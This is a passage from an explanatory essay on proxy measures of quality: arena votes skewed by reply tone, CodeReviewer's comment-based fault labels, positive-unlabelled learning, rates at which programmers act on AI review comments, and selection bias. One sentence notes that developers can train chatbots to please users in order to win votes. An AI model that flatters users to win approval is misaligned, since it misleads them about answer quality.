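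In the raw votes, very positive replies won 64% of their contests with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena, as the site now calls itself, suggests this may be because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and reward it for doing so.

Two of the post's examples show how little a reply's tone has to do with whether it is correct. The very negative reply answers a trick question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It bluntly and correctly says that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The negative reply, which is rather irritable, answers a puzzle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. It concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one.

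The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true order of quality. LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive replies may also tend to be better. If so, the adjustment takes away some credit that cheerful models deserved. An experiment could settle this by giving users the same answer in different tones. Small changes in rank also mean little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first.

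Tone is only part of what the votes measure. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed 241,768 of these contests and likewise found that users preferred a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly disliked a negative one. But users also tended to prefer models that did well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Complex language made replies more popular in mathematics and coding but less popular in most requests for practical advice. Developers can also change the tone of their models, including by training them to please, and the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 12% in mid-2024 to 18% in mid-2025.

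### When sentiment is a fair measure

Sentiment is most reliable as a measure when the goal is to measure satisfaction. If a company wants to know whether people enjoyed talking to its chatbot, it doesn't matter whether they judged the answers correctly. The company still needs responses from typical users, and it needs to separate feelings about the chatbot from feelings about other things, because a user who writes "this is awful" may be talking about their divorce. Similarly, tone is an appropriate measure when tone itself is of interest, for instance if an open-source project wants to know how often its reviewers are abusive.

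Sentiment tracks merit better when people largely agree about what is good. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with simulated markets. Average ratings helped buyers find better products and earn more when they all had the same tastes. When tastes differed, the ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards whichever type of buyer the early ratings happened to favour. A chatbot's overall approval rate could hide the same kind of split between users who want a short answer and users who want a friendly chat.

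Even when people agree on what makes an answer good, their sentiment tracks quality only if they can recognise a good answer. Everyone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants the correct diagnosis, but most of them can't tell from the answer whether they got it. Their replies may be a good guide to whether the explanation was clear and kind, but their thanks are very weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

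## What does receiving a comment say about the quality of the work?

A team can avoid the difficulties of interpreting tone by recording only whether a change received a comment. No program has to interpret the words, and every change gets a value, even if nobody commented on it. But this measure doesn't show why a reviewer commented or why nobody did.

### How CodeReviewer labels code

Li and colleagues used this proxy to build CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset that shares its name with the model they trained on it. They took the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects in each of nine programming languages and kept those with at least 1,500 pull requests and a licence that allowed redistribution. They labelled a diff hunk "suspicious" if it had a comment and "correct" otherwise, and took "suspicious" to mean that the code introduced a bug or broke the project's specifications.

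There were two to three times as many uncommented hunks as commented ones, so the researchers randomly discarded some until the two groups were equal. Balancing the groups this way inflates a model's measured precision, because commented hunks are rarer in real projects. The researchers kept about 266,000 hunks for training and 31,000 each for validation and testing.

Li and colleagues describe the classifier's task both as predicting whether a change needs a comment and as predicting whether it is good enough to accept. The labels only record whether a comment arrived, so they don't quite fit either description. Their guide for rating how informative comments are gives "I'm really impressed by this change!" as an example of the lowest score. A hunk that received this praise would count as suspicious unless their data cleaning removed the comment.

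The proportion of code changes that receive comments also varies more between programming languages than code quality plausibly could. In the larger pool of changes that Li and colleagues used for pre-training, 27% of the C changes had comments, compared with 58% of the Ruby changes. Ruby programmers are unlikely to make twice as many mistakes, so the gap probably has more to do with reviewing habits or how the researchers collected and cleaned the data.

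The share of changes that receive comments also depends on what counts as a comment. About 35% of the Java changes and 37% of the Python changes in the pool had one. In *Towards Automating Code Review at Scale*, Hellendoorn, Tsay and colleagues (2021) found comments on only about 10% of hunks in changes from 245 Java and Python projects. Part of the difference may be that they counted only comments they could match to a later code change.

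### Why sound code gets comments and faulty code gets none

Reviewers have many reasons to comment on sound code. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) says the issues reviewers raise include questions, as well as concerns that turn out not to involve a defect. Hellendoorn and colleagues add that maintainers use reviews to teach contributors a project's norms and style. A newcomer's working code may therefore get a friendly comment explaining how the project names its variables.

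Sometimes a comment is attached to one piece of code but concerns another. In an example from Li and colleagues, a reviewer pointed out that the changes would have to be made in the code generator, the program that writes such code. The label still applies to the hunk under the comment.

A reviewer who notices the same mistake in twelve places may comment only on the first and ask the programmer to fix the others as well. CodeReviewer's rule would then label one hunk suspicious and the other eleven correct. This is especially unhelpful for training, because nearly identical code gets opposite labels.

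A file's name can also affect whether a fault in it attracts a comment, because GitHub and the review tool Gerrit list changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files nearer the top received more comments, even after controlling for factors such as the number of added lines.

These records couldn't rule out that the later files had fewer faults, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they switched the positions of the defective files. Position made no difference for one type of defect. For the other, participants had 64% lower odds of finding the defect when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find it in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) mentions declining attention and the limits of working memory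 as plausible explanations.

Reviewers also run out of time. *Effective Technical Reviews* warns that a reviewer who spends half of a one-hour review on the first changed line probably won't finish. Hellendoorn and colleagues suggest that concentration and the day's other priorities make reviewers inconsistent, and note that review depth varies greatly from person to person. A reviewer who has worked on payments may immediately think of cancelled orders when reading the refund code, while a colleague who mostly designs web pages may not.

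*Does Order Matter?* (2026) distinguishes review activity from review effectiveness. It examines later bug fixes as well as reviewers' attention to find out whether file order matters for software quality. Bug fixes are also a proxy, but they don't depend on what the original reviewer chose to write.

### How much a comment changes the odds

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that reviewers comment on 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

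| | Faulty | Sound | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commented | 180 | 70 | 250 | 72% |
| Uncommented | 120 | 630 | 750 | 16% |
| All changes | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

Comments are useful evidence here, because a commented change is more than four times as likely to be faulty as an uncommented one. But CodeReviewer's rule would mislabel 190 of the 1,000 changes, and these include 120 faulty changes labelled correct, which is 40% of all the faulty changes.

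A comment multiplies the odds of a fault by 60/10, or 6, while the absence of a comment multiplies them by 40/90, or about 0.44. A comment is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than its absence is of soundness, so labelling uncommented code "correct" overstates what the missing comment shows.

The share of commented changes that are faulty depends heavily on the project. If reviewers commented more freely, on 30% of the sound changes, only 46% of commented changes would be faulty. If they commented at the original rates but only 5% of all changes were faulty, the share would be 24%. In training data drawn from several such projects, the same label would therefore correspond to very different chances of a fault.

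### Treating uncommented code as unlabelled

One alternative is to treat uncommented code as unlabelled instead of correct. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning. Some training examples, the positives, are known to have a property, and the rest may or may not have it. Medical records are a typical case, since a patient without a diagnosis may still have the disease.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to learn from such data under two assumptions. In terms of code review, the first is that only faulty changes receive comments. The second is that every faulty change has the same chance c of receiving one, whatever the code looks like. If x stands for everything the model can see about a change, then

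P(comment | x) = c × P(fault | x).

A change receives a comment only if it is faulty and a reviewer comments on the fault. A team can therefore train an ordinary model to predict comments, then divide its predictions by c, the share of faulty changes that receive a comment, to estimate the chance that a change is faulty. If c is 60%, a change with a 30% chance of receiving a comment has a 50% chance of being faulty. A team that only wants to rank changes by risk doesn't need to know c, because dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order.

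To estimate c, Elkan and Noto train the model to predict comments and average its predictions over commented changes held back from training. The reasoning is that these changes are all faulty, so the model's prediction for each should equal c. In a demonstration with artificial data, they labelled 20% of the positives and estimated c at 19.3% from 20 labelled examples.

However, the estimate also requires the labelled examples to be unmistakably positive, and faults in code are rarely so obvious. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faults (c = 60%), but the commented changes look, on average, only 50% likely to be faulty. The model's average prediction for them will be 30%, so the team will think that reviewers catch 30% of faults instead of 60%, and will estimate twice as many faults as there are.

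Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the labels alone are not enough to work out c, the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch. If reviewers comment on 18% of changes, it could be that 30% are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of them, or that 90% are faulty and reviewers catch 20%.

Code review also breaks both of the main assumptions. Reviewers do comment on sound code, and if they do so at a constant rate d, the equation becomes

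P(comment | x) = d + (c − d) × P(fault | x).

In the example of 1,000 changes, 25% received comments. A team that knew c (60%) but ignored d (10%) would divide 25% by 60% and conclude that 42% of changes were faulty. The correct calculation is (25% − 10%) / (60% − 10%), or 30%, but it requires knowing both rates. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* offers a related correction for a model's measured performance, including when some labelled positives are really negative. The correction uses the proportions of positive and negative examples among the unlabelled data, which comments don't reveal either.

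The assumption that c is constant fails because reviewers are more likely to notice some faults than others. Suppose the first and last files in a pull request each have a 30% chance of being faulty, but reviewers catch 60% of faults in the first file and 30% in the last. Reviewers will then comment on 18% of first files and 9% of last files. If the team divides both by an average c of 45%, it will estimate fault rates of 40% and 20%, and wrongly rank the first file as riskier than the last.

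Bekker and colleagues allow the chance of a label to vary with some of an example's features. If reviewers catch only 30% of faults in the last files in a review, each fault they catch there stands for about 3.3 faults. This works only if the chance of a label depends on fewer features than the property itself does. File position is a reasonable candidate, because it affects reviewers' attention and probably has little to do with whether the code works. The subtlety of a fault is harder to handle, because it is part of the code that the model is trying to judge. Their method still assumes that sound code never receives a comment.

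CodeReviewer's even split also makes prevalence harder to estimate. Elkan and Noto's estimate requires a single random sample of all changes, with uncommented ones in their natural proportion. Once a team has discarded most of the uncommented changes, it can recover this proportion only if it recorded how many it discarded.

### What the comments are about

*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026) examines a random sample of 383 of the 117,739 examples in CodeReviewer's training data for comment writing, each of which pairs a diff hunk with a comment. Two reviewers independently judged whether each comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the hunk alone. Their agreement was substantial (0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they settled disagreements by discussion.

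They classed 184 pairs, or 48%, as misaligned:

| Type | Problem with the comment | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No action requested | Asks for clarification | 56 |
| | Describes or acknowledges something | 32 |
| | Refers to the pull request without a clear purpose | 9 |
| | Casual chat | 1 |
| Missing context | Impossible to infer from the hunk alone | 44 |
| | Refers to code elsewhere in the file | 14 |
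| | Refers to another change, an earlier comment or a web link | 3 |
| Unclear | Ambiguous or incomplete | 20 |
| | Reviewer is unsure whether there is a problem | 5 |

Earlier inspections found fewer problems. *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) judged 98 of 270 training comments (36%) to be noisy, meaning that they were unclear or didn't request a specific improvement. For *Code Review Automation* (Tufano, Dabić and colleagues, 2024), pairs of evaluators inspected 2,291 examples from several datasets. According to *Too Noisy To Learn*, the noise rate they found was 25% across three benchmarks and 32% for CodeReviewer's test data.

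The higher figure of 48% seems to come mainly from a stricter standard. Centellas-Claros and colleagues also rejected comments that may have been useful but relied on information outside the hunk. If they had accepted these 61 pairs, their figure would be 123 out of 383, or 32%.

None of these percentages measures how often "suspicious" is wrong as a label for faulty code. A comment that relies on missing context may identify a serious fault, and a question about cancelled orders may lead the programmer to discover one. A clear, actionable comment may only ask for a better variable name.

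### Cleaning the data with language models

Li and colleagues had already cleaned their data with hand-written rules and a simple classifier, so later researchers found the noise that this cleaning had missed. Liu and colleagues used three language models to identify it. When they kept only the comments that GPT-3.5 classified as valid, the share of valid comments in their labelled sample rose from 64% to 85%. But this filter also removed almost two-thirds of the valid comments. It reduced the full training set from 117,739 examples to 39,625.

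The researchers then retrained the CodeReviewer model on the smaller set. They scored its comments with BLEU-4, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reviewer's comment on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score rose from 5.73 to 6.04, and the score on test examples where the human comment was valid rose from 6.17 to 6.97. Training on a random selection of the same size gave an overall score of 5.63, so the improvement came from choosing better comments. These scores are very low, although a good comment can score badly just because it uses different words.

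The researchers also rated comments by hand for 100 test examples. Average informativeness rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and relevance from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. They didn't assess whether the comments were logically correct, because this often depends on code outside the change. A specific, confident comment about a fault that doesn't exist could therefore score highly.

GPT-3.5 was more precise when given only the comment than when also given the code. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer input may have distracted it. A filter without access to the code can identify a vague comment but can't determine whether a clear one is right. Cleaning the data this way can teach a model to write more like a helpful reviewer, but it does much less to establish which code was faulty.

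Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried to improve the filter by describing their types of misalignment in the instructions, but this made little difference. On their sample, the best F1 score for identifying valid comments was 0.65 with the earlier instructions and 0.63 with the new ones, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old and weak by late-2026 standards, so current models might do considerably better.

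Even a perfect filter would not correct the labels on uncommented code. In the example of 1,000 changes, it could remove all 70 comments on sound code, but 120 faulty changes without comments would still be labeled "correct".

### Predicting comments from the size of a change

In *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) tested how much understanding of code it takes to predict CodeReviewer's labels. They had surveyed 24 studies of automated code review and found that 15 compared their models only with other hard-to-interpret neural networks, or with nothing. Without a simple point of comparison, it's difficult to tell whether a score is impressive.

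They listed 11 features that capture the size and complexity of a change and tried all 2,047 possible combinations in a decision tree, a model that sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions. The combination they chose had six features:

- the length of the patch
- the number of added lines
- the number of changed lines
- the average length of a token (roughly a word or symbol)
- the proportion of tokens that are "if"
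- the length of the old file

They also gave these features to a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Training and testing took about 10 seconds for the tree and 37 seconds for the network, on a laptop without a graphics processor. The comparison models were transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The largest, CodeReviewer, has 223 million parameters.

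| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 74.5% | 46.1% | 56.9% | 65.2% |
| T5 | 70.8% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| CodeT5 | 70.4% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
| Decision tree, six features | 74.3% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 69.3% |
| Small network, six features | 75.9% | 57.9% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| CodeReviewer | 78.6% | 65.6% | 71.5% | 73.9% |

Both simple models had higher F1 scores and accuracy than the three transformers Li and colleagues used as baselines. CodeReviewer did only slightly better than the simple models. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on this evenly split data, so the small network achieved more than four-fifths of CodeReviewer's improvement over chance without analyzing the code in any meaningful sense.

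The experiment doesn't show that comments are unrelated to faults. Longer changes give programmers more opportunities to make mistakes, so the same features might also predict faults. But size would predict comments even if reviewers commented at random. If every line had a 2% chance of attracting a comment, a 5-line hunk would have about a 10% chance of receiving at least one, and a 50-line hunk about 64%. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the labels can't separate them.

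The invented example also shows that a model's score is a poor measure of its ability to find faults. Suppose a team keeps all 250 commented changes and a random 250 of the uncommented ones, and about 40 of the uncommented changes are faulty. A perfect fault detector would flag 220 changes, 180 of them with comments. Measured against the comments, it would have a precision of 82%, a recall of 72% and an accuracy of 78%. These scores are only slightly better than CodeReviewer's, and a model that learned reviewers' habits could easily beat them.

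Hellendoorn and colleagues found other signs that comments are partly arbitrary. Their models usually stopped improving after about one pass through the training data, and larger models did little better than small ones. They leave open how much of the variation is random and how much a model could predict if it knew more about the reviewer and the team's other conversations. As with reviewer strictness, that information could help a model predict comments without helping it find faults.

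To learn whether comments are linked to faults after accounting for the size of a change, researchers would need to compare commented and uncommented hunks of similar size. Experts would have to judge the code without knowing which hunks had received comments.

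## Is a review comment good if someone acted on it?

Another kind of proxy uses what programmers do after reading a review comment as evidence of whether the comment, often written by an AI reviewer, was correct and worth making. This differs from the earlier use of a comment's arrival as evidence about the code.

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists the outcomes that studies of AI reviewers in industry have treated as evidence of usefulness, including applied edits, resolved comments and later code changes. The paper describes a code change that follows a comment as a recorded response, a description that fits all of these measures well.

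### Three ways to record an action

The simplest record of whether someone acted on a comment is the status of its thread. On GitHub, the programmer, a reviewer or a maintainer can mark a thread as resolved. A resolved thread means that someone considers the discussion finished, but the programmer may have fixed the fault or may have decided that the comment was wrong. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) added a menu of reasons for resolving comments from Copilot, its AI reviewer: "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". A plain "resolved" status covers all three, although only "Addressed" suggests that anyone followed the advice.

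A team can also check whether the commented code changes. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BitsAI-CR*, describe how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does this for its own AI reviewer. Each week, it takes the comments that programmers have seen and calculates

outdated rate = comments with a later change to any flagged line / all comments seen.

A program can do this without understanding the code, but the change may have nothing to do with the comment. If the programmer of the refund code renames a variable on the line about cancelled orders, the colleague's question will count as acted on. The researchers acknowledge that the rate doesn't prove that programmers were responding to the comments.

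The third option is to look for the suggested edit itself. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When a comment contained replacement code, the study counted the suggestion as adopted if the programmer's next version was closer to the suggestion than to the original and the change survived in the merged code. Programmers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

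This links comments to changes more closely, but it misses cases where a reviewer persuades a programmer to abandon a bad idea, because the pull request then closes without merging. An adopted edit also isn't necessarily a good one. Adopted suggestions from AI agents were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than those from human reviewers. Some of the extra code may have been worthwhile, for example if it added a missing safety check, but adoption alone can't show that.

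Teams often prefer these measures to ratings because the data come from work that programmers do anyway. At Google, programmers clicked a feedback button on few of AutoCommenter's comments, and ByteDance found likes and dislikes too sparse for anything but supplementary analysis. A program, however, can compare the code before and after every comment. Changing code also takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up, so programmers are less likely to do it just to be polite.

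A company can also ask its programmers directly. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer at the appliance maker Beko, programmers labelled each comment to show whether they had implemented it. This records the programmers' own account, but it requires extra work that the other measures avoid.

### Google's estimate

Vijayvergiya and colleagues wanted to know how often programmers fix what AutoCommenter flags but don't click anything. They collected 6,000 pairs of file versions, each pairing the version that drew the comment with the one the programmer eventually merged. After matching up the lines, they found that the tool no longer made the same comment on the merged version in 50% of the pairs.

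A comment can also disappear because of an unrelated change, so the researchers read a random sample of 40 of the pairs in which the comment had disappeared. In 80% of them, the programmer had directly fixed the issue. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives their estimate that programmers resolve about 40% of the comments.

The 80% is based on 32 pairs out of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, which would put the resolution rate between 33% and 45%. The researchers also sampled only pairs where the comment had disappeared. If programmers sometimes fixed an issue in a way the tool didn't recognise, the true rate would be higher.

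Even an exact rate wouldn't show how many of the comments were worth making. Reviewers at Google can click a "Please fix" button under an automated comment to tell the programmer to deal with it before merging, so some programmers may comply without agreeing. Google's raters also found comments that were correct but trivial, such as one about a missing full stop. Going back to add it may take more of the programmer's time than it is worth, but the comment counts as resolved once it is added.

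### When the line changes but the problem remains

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, illustrates the trouble with line changes using a function called parse_quantity, which turns text into a number. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, when it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then goes through four more versions:

| Version | Change | Problem still present? | Commented line changed? | Code rejects −3? |
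|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | Programmer reformats the code | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | New check rejects negative numbers but accepts zero | Yes, for zero | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Check moves to a helper function, which also rejects zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Change to the helper makes it accept zero again | Yes, for zero | Yes | Yes |

A team that checks only the commented line will consider the problem resolved from version 1 onwards, while one that reruns the reviewer's example will consider it resolved from version 2. Only version 3 is correct. The last change is especially hard to catch because it is in the helper, and the function that the reviewer commented on stays the same.

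Alenezi generated artificial histories of this kind for 441 review comments, based on 12 types of problem in small Python programs. Hidden tests determined whether the problem was present after each change. Alenezi compared these results with a simple rule that permanently marked a problem as resolved once the commented lines no longer appeared word for word.

Of the 631 versions that still had the problem, the rule treated 460 (72.9%) as resolved. It also missed 41 of the 561 fixed versions, because the programmer had added code around the commented line without changing the line itself. Excluding versions that the tests couldn't assess, the rule was right about only 53% of those it treated as resolved.

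These figures don't give an error rate for GitHub or any other real platform, because Alenezi chose how often each kind of change occurred and the rule is simpler than the one GitHub uses to mark comments as outdated. The mix of changes strongly affects the error rate. Cosmetic edits such as reformatting made up 194 of the 631 versions, and the rule got all of them wrong. Without them, its error rate would have been 61%. The type of mistake does carry over to real projects, since no rule based only on changed lines can distinguish reformatting from a fix.

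Tests did better. Rerunning the reviewer's example after each change cut the share of remaining problems that were mistaken for resolved to 37%, and adding two more tests cut it to 11%. But many comments concern readability or design, which tests can't check. Even for these simple programs, two independently written sets of tests disagreed about 92 of 1,284 versions, partly because the comments were ambiguous.

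### Which comments people resolve

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI agents from 342 Python projects on GitHub. They counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread resolved. The resolution rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. Two other agents had too few comments to compare.

The agents commented on different things, so this ranking doesn't show that Copilot's comments were the best. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, where the code lacks some behaviour or gets it wrong. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments did, while 22% suggested alternative approaches and 20% dealt with documentation.

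Those percentages describe the mix of resolved comments, not how often people resolved each type. The researchers also give rates for two broader groups. After leaving out threads that AI agents had closed themselves and adding comments that programmers had accepted in a reply, the rate was 67% for comments on whether the code works and 74% for comments on how easy it is to read and maintain. People were slightly less likely to act on the comments that mattered most for finding faults.

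Whether programmers act on a comment probably depends partly on how easy it is to do so. Programmers accepted 75.5% of comments that included ready-made replacement code and 64.6% of those that didn't. At ByteDance, programmers changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling but only 18.9% of comments about errors in algorithms or business logic. An AI reviewer may well be right about spelling more often than about logic, which would explain some of the gap. But a logic error also takes longer to understand, and the fix may belong on a different line.

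ByteDance uses the outdated rate, together with expert judgements of precision, to decide which review rules to retire. A rule whose comments are usually correct can still be dropped if programmers rarely change the code. That makes sense for pedantic rules, but it could also remove warnings about serious problems that are awkward to fix.

Studies that require evidence of a relevant code change tend to find much lower rates. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined AI reviewers that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. They counted a comment as addressed only if later changes fully dealt with at least one specific, actionable point in it. Language models made these judgements and matched human labels on about 92% of 150 test comments. Programmers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and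 60% of the human ones.

The published rates vary widely (the Beko figure is as cited by Alenezi):

| What counts as acting on a comment | AI reviewers | Human reviewers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer reports implementing it | 73.8% | | *Automated Code Review In Practice* |
| Somebody marks the thread as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | | Cynthia and colleagues |
| Comment disappears because of a direct fix | about 40% | | Vijayvergiya and colleagues |
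| Any flagged line changes (Go code) | 26.7% | 35–46% | Sun, Xu and colleagues |
| Later changes deal with a specific point | 0.9–19.2% | 60% | Sun, Kuang and colleagues |
| Programmer adopts the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% | Zhong and colleagues |

The definition explains only part of the spread, because the studies also cover different companies, projects and tools. The comments in the GitHub Actions study came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that are now far out of date. Still, someone can close a thread without changing the code, so a resolution rate based on thread status can't be compared with one based on repairs.

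### Newcomers and experienced contributors

The same comment may also get a different response depending on who receives it. Sun, Kuang and colleagues grouped programmers by the number of commits (saved sets of changes) that they had already made to the project. These rates cover only comments that made a specific point:

| Programmer's earlier commits | AI comments addressed | Human comments addressed |
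|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 16.1% of 218 | 80.1% of 558 |
| 31–124 | 16.1% of 639 | 82.1% of 140 |
| 125–319 | 12.1% of 642 | 71.8% of 131 |
| 320–1,013 | 4.5% of 763 | 81.2% of 32 |
| 1,014–4,316 | 3.3% of 728 | 60.7% of 28 |

The researchers suggest that AI reviews may be more helpful to newcomers. This is plausible because newcomers probably make more of the routine mistakes an AI reviewer can recognise. But newcomers may also accept bad advice because they don't know the project well enough to reject it, or because they want their code merged. Experienced contributors may have good reasons to reject a comment, or they may have seen so many useless comments that they no longer read them.

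The responses to human reviewers, in the last column, provide a partial check. If newcomers were simply more obedient, this column should show a similar decline. It does decline, but much less steeply, and its lowest figure is based on only 28 comments. Experience therefore seems to affect how people treat AI comments in particular. This doesn't settle whether experienced contributors are right to ignore AI comments, since ignoring a colleague also has social consequences that ignoring a program doesn't.

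Differences between tools could also contribute. Programmers addressed 25.7% of the specific comments from the most successful tool and 1.1% of those from the least successful. Suppose the first tool wrote 60% of the comments that newcomers received and 9% of those that experienced contributors received, and the second tool wrote the rest. Newcomers would then address about 16% of their comments and experienced contributors about 3%, even if both groups responded to each tool in the same way. Tool differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers' statistical model included the tool and experience was still the strongest predictor for AI comments. But the researchers caution that the model shows associations, not causes.

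Contributors who act on fewer comments can give a more reliable signal of which comments are correct. Suppose that half of all comments are correct, and that newcomers act on 16% of comments whether they are correct or not. Experienced contributors act on 6% of the correct comments and 0.6% of the incorrect ones, or 3.3% overall. Half of the comments that newcomers act on are then correct, compared with 91% for experienced contributors. A team that pooled the two groups would get most of its positive labels from newcomers, whose actions don't depend on whether a comment is correct.

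### Why people leave comments unresolved

The reasons people give for not resolving a comment help to test these explanations. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and sorted them by the reason the programmer gave. In 112, the programmer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, often for reasons specific to the project. The programmer considered the suggestion incorrect in only 67. In others, the programmer postponed the work, passed it to someone else or accepted a known drawback.

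In the largest group, of 114 discussions, the programmer had accepted the comment. Many programmers had replied "Fixed" or "Done" without marking the thread as resolved. A team that treated every unresolved comment as bad would therefore have mislabelled almost a quarter of the sample because of this group alone.

The researchers also compared core developers, the most active 20% in each project, with everyone else. Core developers defended a deliberate design choice in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for the others. They accepted the comment in 19%, compared with 32%. This fits the idea that experienced contributors often reject advice because they know something about the project that the AI reviewer doesn't. (Core developers also accounted for 78% of the Copilot comments that programmers resolved on their own pull requests, but they may simply have received more comments.)

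Most people gave no reason for leaving a comment unresolved. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, and the people who replied may not be typical. Replies were even rarer in the GitHub Actions study, where Sun, Kuang and colleagues found 50 among roughly 4,200 AI comments that programmers hadn't addressed. In 64% of these replies, the programmer defended the existing code. In another 10%, the programmer planned to follow the advice later, which would be too late for the comment to count as addressed in that pull request.

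## Why does a model trained on filtered examples behave differently on the rest?

Proxy events leave out many examples, and a model can be accurate on those that remain but badly wrong about the rest.

### What a filter does to the probabilities

To isolate the effect of the filter, assume the labels are right, so that proxy and target are the same. Let Y be 1 if a change has a fault and 0 if it is sound, and let X be everything the model can see about the change. The selection variable S is 1 if the change passed the filter and entered the training data, and 0 if it didn't.

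A flexible model with plenty of filtered data learns P(Y | X, S = 1), the chance of a fault among changes that look like this one and passed the filter. Once deployed, it meets every change, so it needs P(Y | X), the chance among all changes that look like this one. Bayes' rule connects the two, most simply in terms of odds (a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, or just 3):

odds of a fault given X and S = 1 = odds of a fault given X × r(X)

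r(X) = P(S = 1 | X, faulty) / P(S = 1 | X, sound)

The ratio r(X) is the rate at which faulty changes pass the filter divided by the rate for sound changes that look the same to the model. In the earlier example, where reviewers commented on 60% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, r(X) is 6 for every change.

If r(X) is 1 everywhere, the two probabilities are equal and the model learns the right one. Selection is then said to depend only on X. Such a filter can still strongly favour some kinds of change. Suppose a company's experts check half of all changes to payment code and 2% of the rest, choosing at random within each group. Payment code will be heavily overrepresented in their data, but within each group faulty changes are as likely to be checked as sound ones. A model that can see which files a change touches can therefore learn the right chance of a fault for each group.

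The condition often fails because the person who selects the examples knows more than the model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who sees things missing from the recorded data, and Guerdan and colleagues mention social workers who learn about a family over the phone. If the company's experts prefer to check changes whose programmer sounded unsure in a meeting, faulty changes will probably pass the filter more often than sound ones that look identical to the model.

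### When selection depends only on X

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) brought the problem from economics into machine learning. The paper treats selection that depends only on X as the most important case for people who build classifiers. It recommends giving the model every variable that influenced selection, even those with no direct effect on the outcome.

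Even then, the model may have few examples of some kinds. If a project has 900 routine changes and 100 changes to payment code, a filter that passes half of the routine changes but only 2% of the payment changes will leave 450 routine changes and 2 payment changes in the training data. With two examples, the observed fault rate for payment code can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A hundred times as much data would largely solve this, because the model would have 200 payment changes to learn from.

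How much the uneven mix matters also depends on the learning method. Zadrozny showed that some methods, such as logistic regression, depend in the long run only on the chance of each outcome given X, so a filter of this kind reduces the number of examples they learn from but doesn't bias their predictions. Others, such as naive Bayes (which treats each feature as separate evidence), also depend on how common each kind of example is.

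Zadrozny tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. The bias did less harm to logistic regression as the training set grew, but the error rate of naive Bayes rose with more of the biased data. Decision trees did well, although the theory had predicted that the bias would harm them.

The reassuring result for logistic regression holds only if the model has the right form. If risk rises with the size of a change up to a point and then levels off, a model that can represent only a steady rise will fit best where there are the most examples. When a filter passes mainly small changes, the model will therefore predict the risk of large ones poorly.

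More data doesn't help if the filter never passes a certain kind of example. This can easily happen when a model does its own filtering. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker learns the outcome only for cases that its current model accepts. A range of possible models accept only one kind of case. Under any of these models, every recorded outcome is the same, so the data can't correct the model's predictions for the cases it rejects.

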